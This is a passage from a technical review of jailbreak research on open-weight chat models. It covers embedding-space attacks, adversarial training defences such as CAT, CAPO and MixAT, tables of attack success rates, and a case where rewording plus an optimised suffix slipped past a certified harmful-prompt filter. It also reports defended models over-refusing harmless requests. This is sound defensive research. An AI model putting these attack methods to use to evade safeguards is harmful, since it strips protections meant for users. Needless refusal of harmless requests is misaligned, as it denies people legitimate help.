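In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised one set of embeddings on a quarter of a collection of harmful requests. Given these embeddings, Llama-2 complied with 93.6% of the remaining requests, compared with 88.8% when it was instead fine-tuned to remove its safety training.

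Both figures include any answer without a refusal phrase, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Someone who has the weights can already remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so embedding attacks make misuse easier but don't enable new kinds of misuse.

The same paper also uses the attack more constructively, to test whether a model has really forgotten something. Llama-2 correctly answered 34.5% of a set of questions about Harry Potter, and a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. With embedding attacks, the second model gave a correct answer at least once to 30.9% of the questions. Sampling that model 100 times per question reached 27.8%, so most of the hidden knowledge was accessible without attacking the embeddings.

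### Training refusals on perturbed embeddings

A fast attack is also useful to a defender, who has to run it thousands of times during training. In early 2024, Mazeika et al. published R2D2, which trains a model to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) replaces the suffixes with embedding perturbations and cites FreeLB, SMART and ALUM as forerunners. Those methods aimed mainly to improve accuracy, whereas continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method introduced in the paper, aims to make refusals hold up under attack.

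Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The perturbation makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the part of the perturbation added to token $i$. The model then learns from

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta^*) \big] + \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \big].$$

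The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term uses ordinary requests $x'$ with helpful answers $y'$, because a model can satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely stop rewarding progress on the first two terms beyond a cut-off.

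This is the nested objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attack no longer raises the same loss that training lowers. Instead, the attack steers the model towards one particular harmful answer, and training pushes it away from that answer and towards a refusal.

Jailbreak research also kept the perturbation budget, which ranged from 5% to 10% of the average length of a model's token embeddings and applied to each token. Miyato and colleagues had used a budget of a similar order, about 2% of the length of a whole review's embedding vector, but applied it to the full text.

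A second method, CAPO, does without the ordinary requests. It compares the trained model with the original one, whose parameters are $\theta_0$:

$$h = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \Big)^2 .$$

The loss is lowest when the preference for refusing has grown by exactly $1/(2\beta)$, so moving the model further from the original does not reduce it. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger change, and in the experiments it made the model more robust but less useful.

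### How much computation embeddings save

R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to compute one adversarial example from scratch, about 128 times as many as the 20 CAT needs. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduces the computation for a whole training run by a factor of 299.

That figure matches the total they list for CAPO. They list 234,000 passes for CAT, which would make the saving about 700-fold, but that total doesn't match the other numbers in the row. With 20 passes for each of 64 examples over 780 updates, CAT would need about a million passes, making the saving about 166-fold.

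### Does it stop real text?

Xhonneux and colleagues took up a question from the classifier years, whether training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks that use actual words. They tested GCG, PAIR and a third attack on 40 harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. CAT lowered the average success rate on every model, although PAIR still worked well against two of them. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted all three attacks on all 40 requests when trained with CAPO. With so few requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

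Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no protection, so the perturbations were necessary. A single attack step worked about as well as ten but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models, all variants of one small model, Gemma.

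Unlike the sentiment classifiers, these models became less capable as larger budgets made them more robust, a trade-off long familiar from image models. Some of the loss didn't show up in standard knowledge tests, which omit the chat format, so a model can score well on them while refusing nearly everything in chat. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data, and polite wording also got harmful requests past it.

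### Perturbing rewritten requests

*MixAT* found that CAT was much weaker against fluent rewording than against GCG. Its remedy is to perturb the embeddings of a reworded request as well as those of the original. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings, the training inputs come from

$$\big\{ x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \big\} .$$

A language model writes the rewordings using persuasion techniques. About half of the training batches use these rewordings, the other half use the plain request, and all of them include a perturbation.

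The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. The first three columns of figures give the success rates of individual attacks on 40 harmful requests. The next column gives the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded, one of which was simply making the request. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

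| Training | GCG | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | Any of the seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewording only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

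Models best resisted the kind of attack they had trained on, as classifiers had in HotFlip's experiments. R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but few rewordings, and training on rewordings alone had the opposite result. Training on perturbed rewordings protected fairly well against both, and it also helped against PAIR, which was not used in training.

The results for PAIR contradict those of Xhonneux and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. In the table, the rate is 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the CAT model they released. PAIR's results depend on chance and on which model does the rewriting, and the two sets of 40 requests may not be identical. Still, the two rankings are reversed, so neither is reliable.

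The abstract of *MixAT* claims that its defence fails against at least one attack on under 20% of requests, compared with over 50% for earlier defences. On Llama-3-8B, the detailed results fall outside both ranges, with a rate of 25% for MixAT and 40% for the released version of latent adversarial training, an earlier defence that perturbs a model's inner layers. MixAT's rate was 15% on Zephyr (12.5% in the running text), 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B.

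MixAT also increases refusals more than the results for Zephyr suggest. With MixAT, the other three models answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with at least 98% when undefended. Refusing so many harmless requests would frustrate many users, and part of the models' robustness may come from refusing more often.

Training Zephyr with MixAT cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding a small share of GCG suffixes raised the cost to about $80. When the defenders computed all the attacks in advance on the original model instead of generating new ones during training, the rate at which any attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. This supports the earlier suspicion that training on HotFlip examples helped because Ebrahimi and colleagues kept generating new ones.

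Research on the method continues. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still argues for working with embeddings on the grounds that strong jailbreak prompts take too long to find during training. The success rates above come from open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024 and aren't estimates for the commercial models of 2026.

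### A certificate with a familiar gap

Jailbreak research also kept certification. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues published a defence that takes every substring of a prompt and uses a second model to check whether any of them is harmful. If an attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request, the original request is always one of the substrings, so the defence detects the attack at least as reliably as the second model detects the request alone.

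The guarantee holds only if the prompt contains a recognisably harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues replaced the words that made a request recognisable with vague ones and optimised a suffix for the new wording. In their published example, the model began its reply with harmful text, and the second model classified neither the request nor the suffix as harmful. The certificates for movie reviews had a similar gap.

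### What passed from classifiers to chat models

The new goal explains most of what jailbreak research dropped. As Zou and colleagues point out, no change to a prompt should make a chat model produce harmful content, so any prompt that does is a successful attack, whatever it means. Fluency became optional for the same reason, although Geisler and colleagues note that an attacker can still add a fluency term to the loss, as GBDA did.

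| | Attacks and defences for classifiers | Jailbreak research |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Gradient shortlists of token swaps (HotFlip, AutoPrompt) | GCG, with a shortlist for every position |
| Kept | Relaxation of the choice of token (GBDA) | Gradient descent on relaxed prompts |
| Kept | Min-max training on embeddings (FreeLB) | CAT, CAPO and MixAT |
| Dropped | Preserving the original text's meaning | Any prompt that works is allowed |
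| Dropped in attacks, kept in training | Small perturbation budgets | No limit for attackers with open weights |
| Usually dropped | Fluent text | Nonsense suffixes, though rewording attacks stay fluent |
| Changed | A wrong label | A target response |
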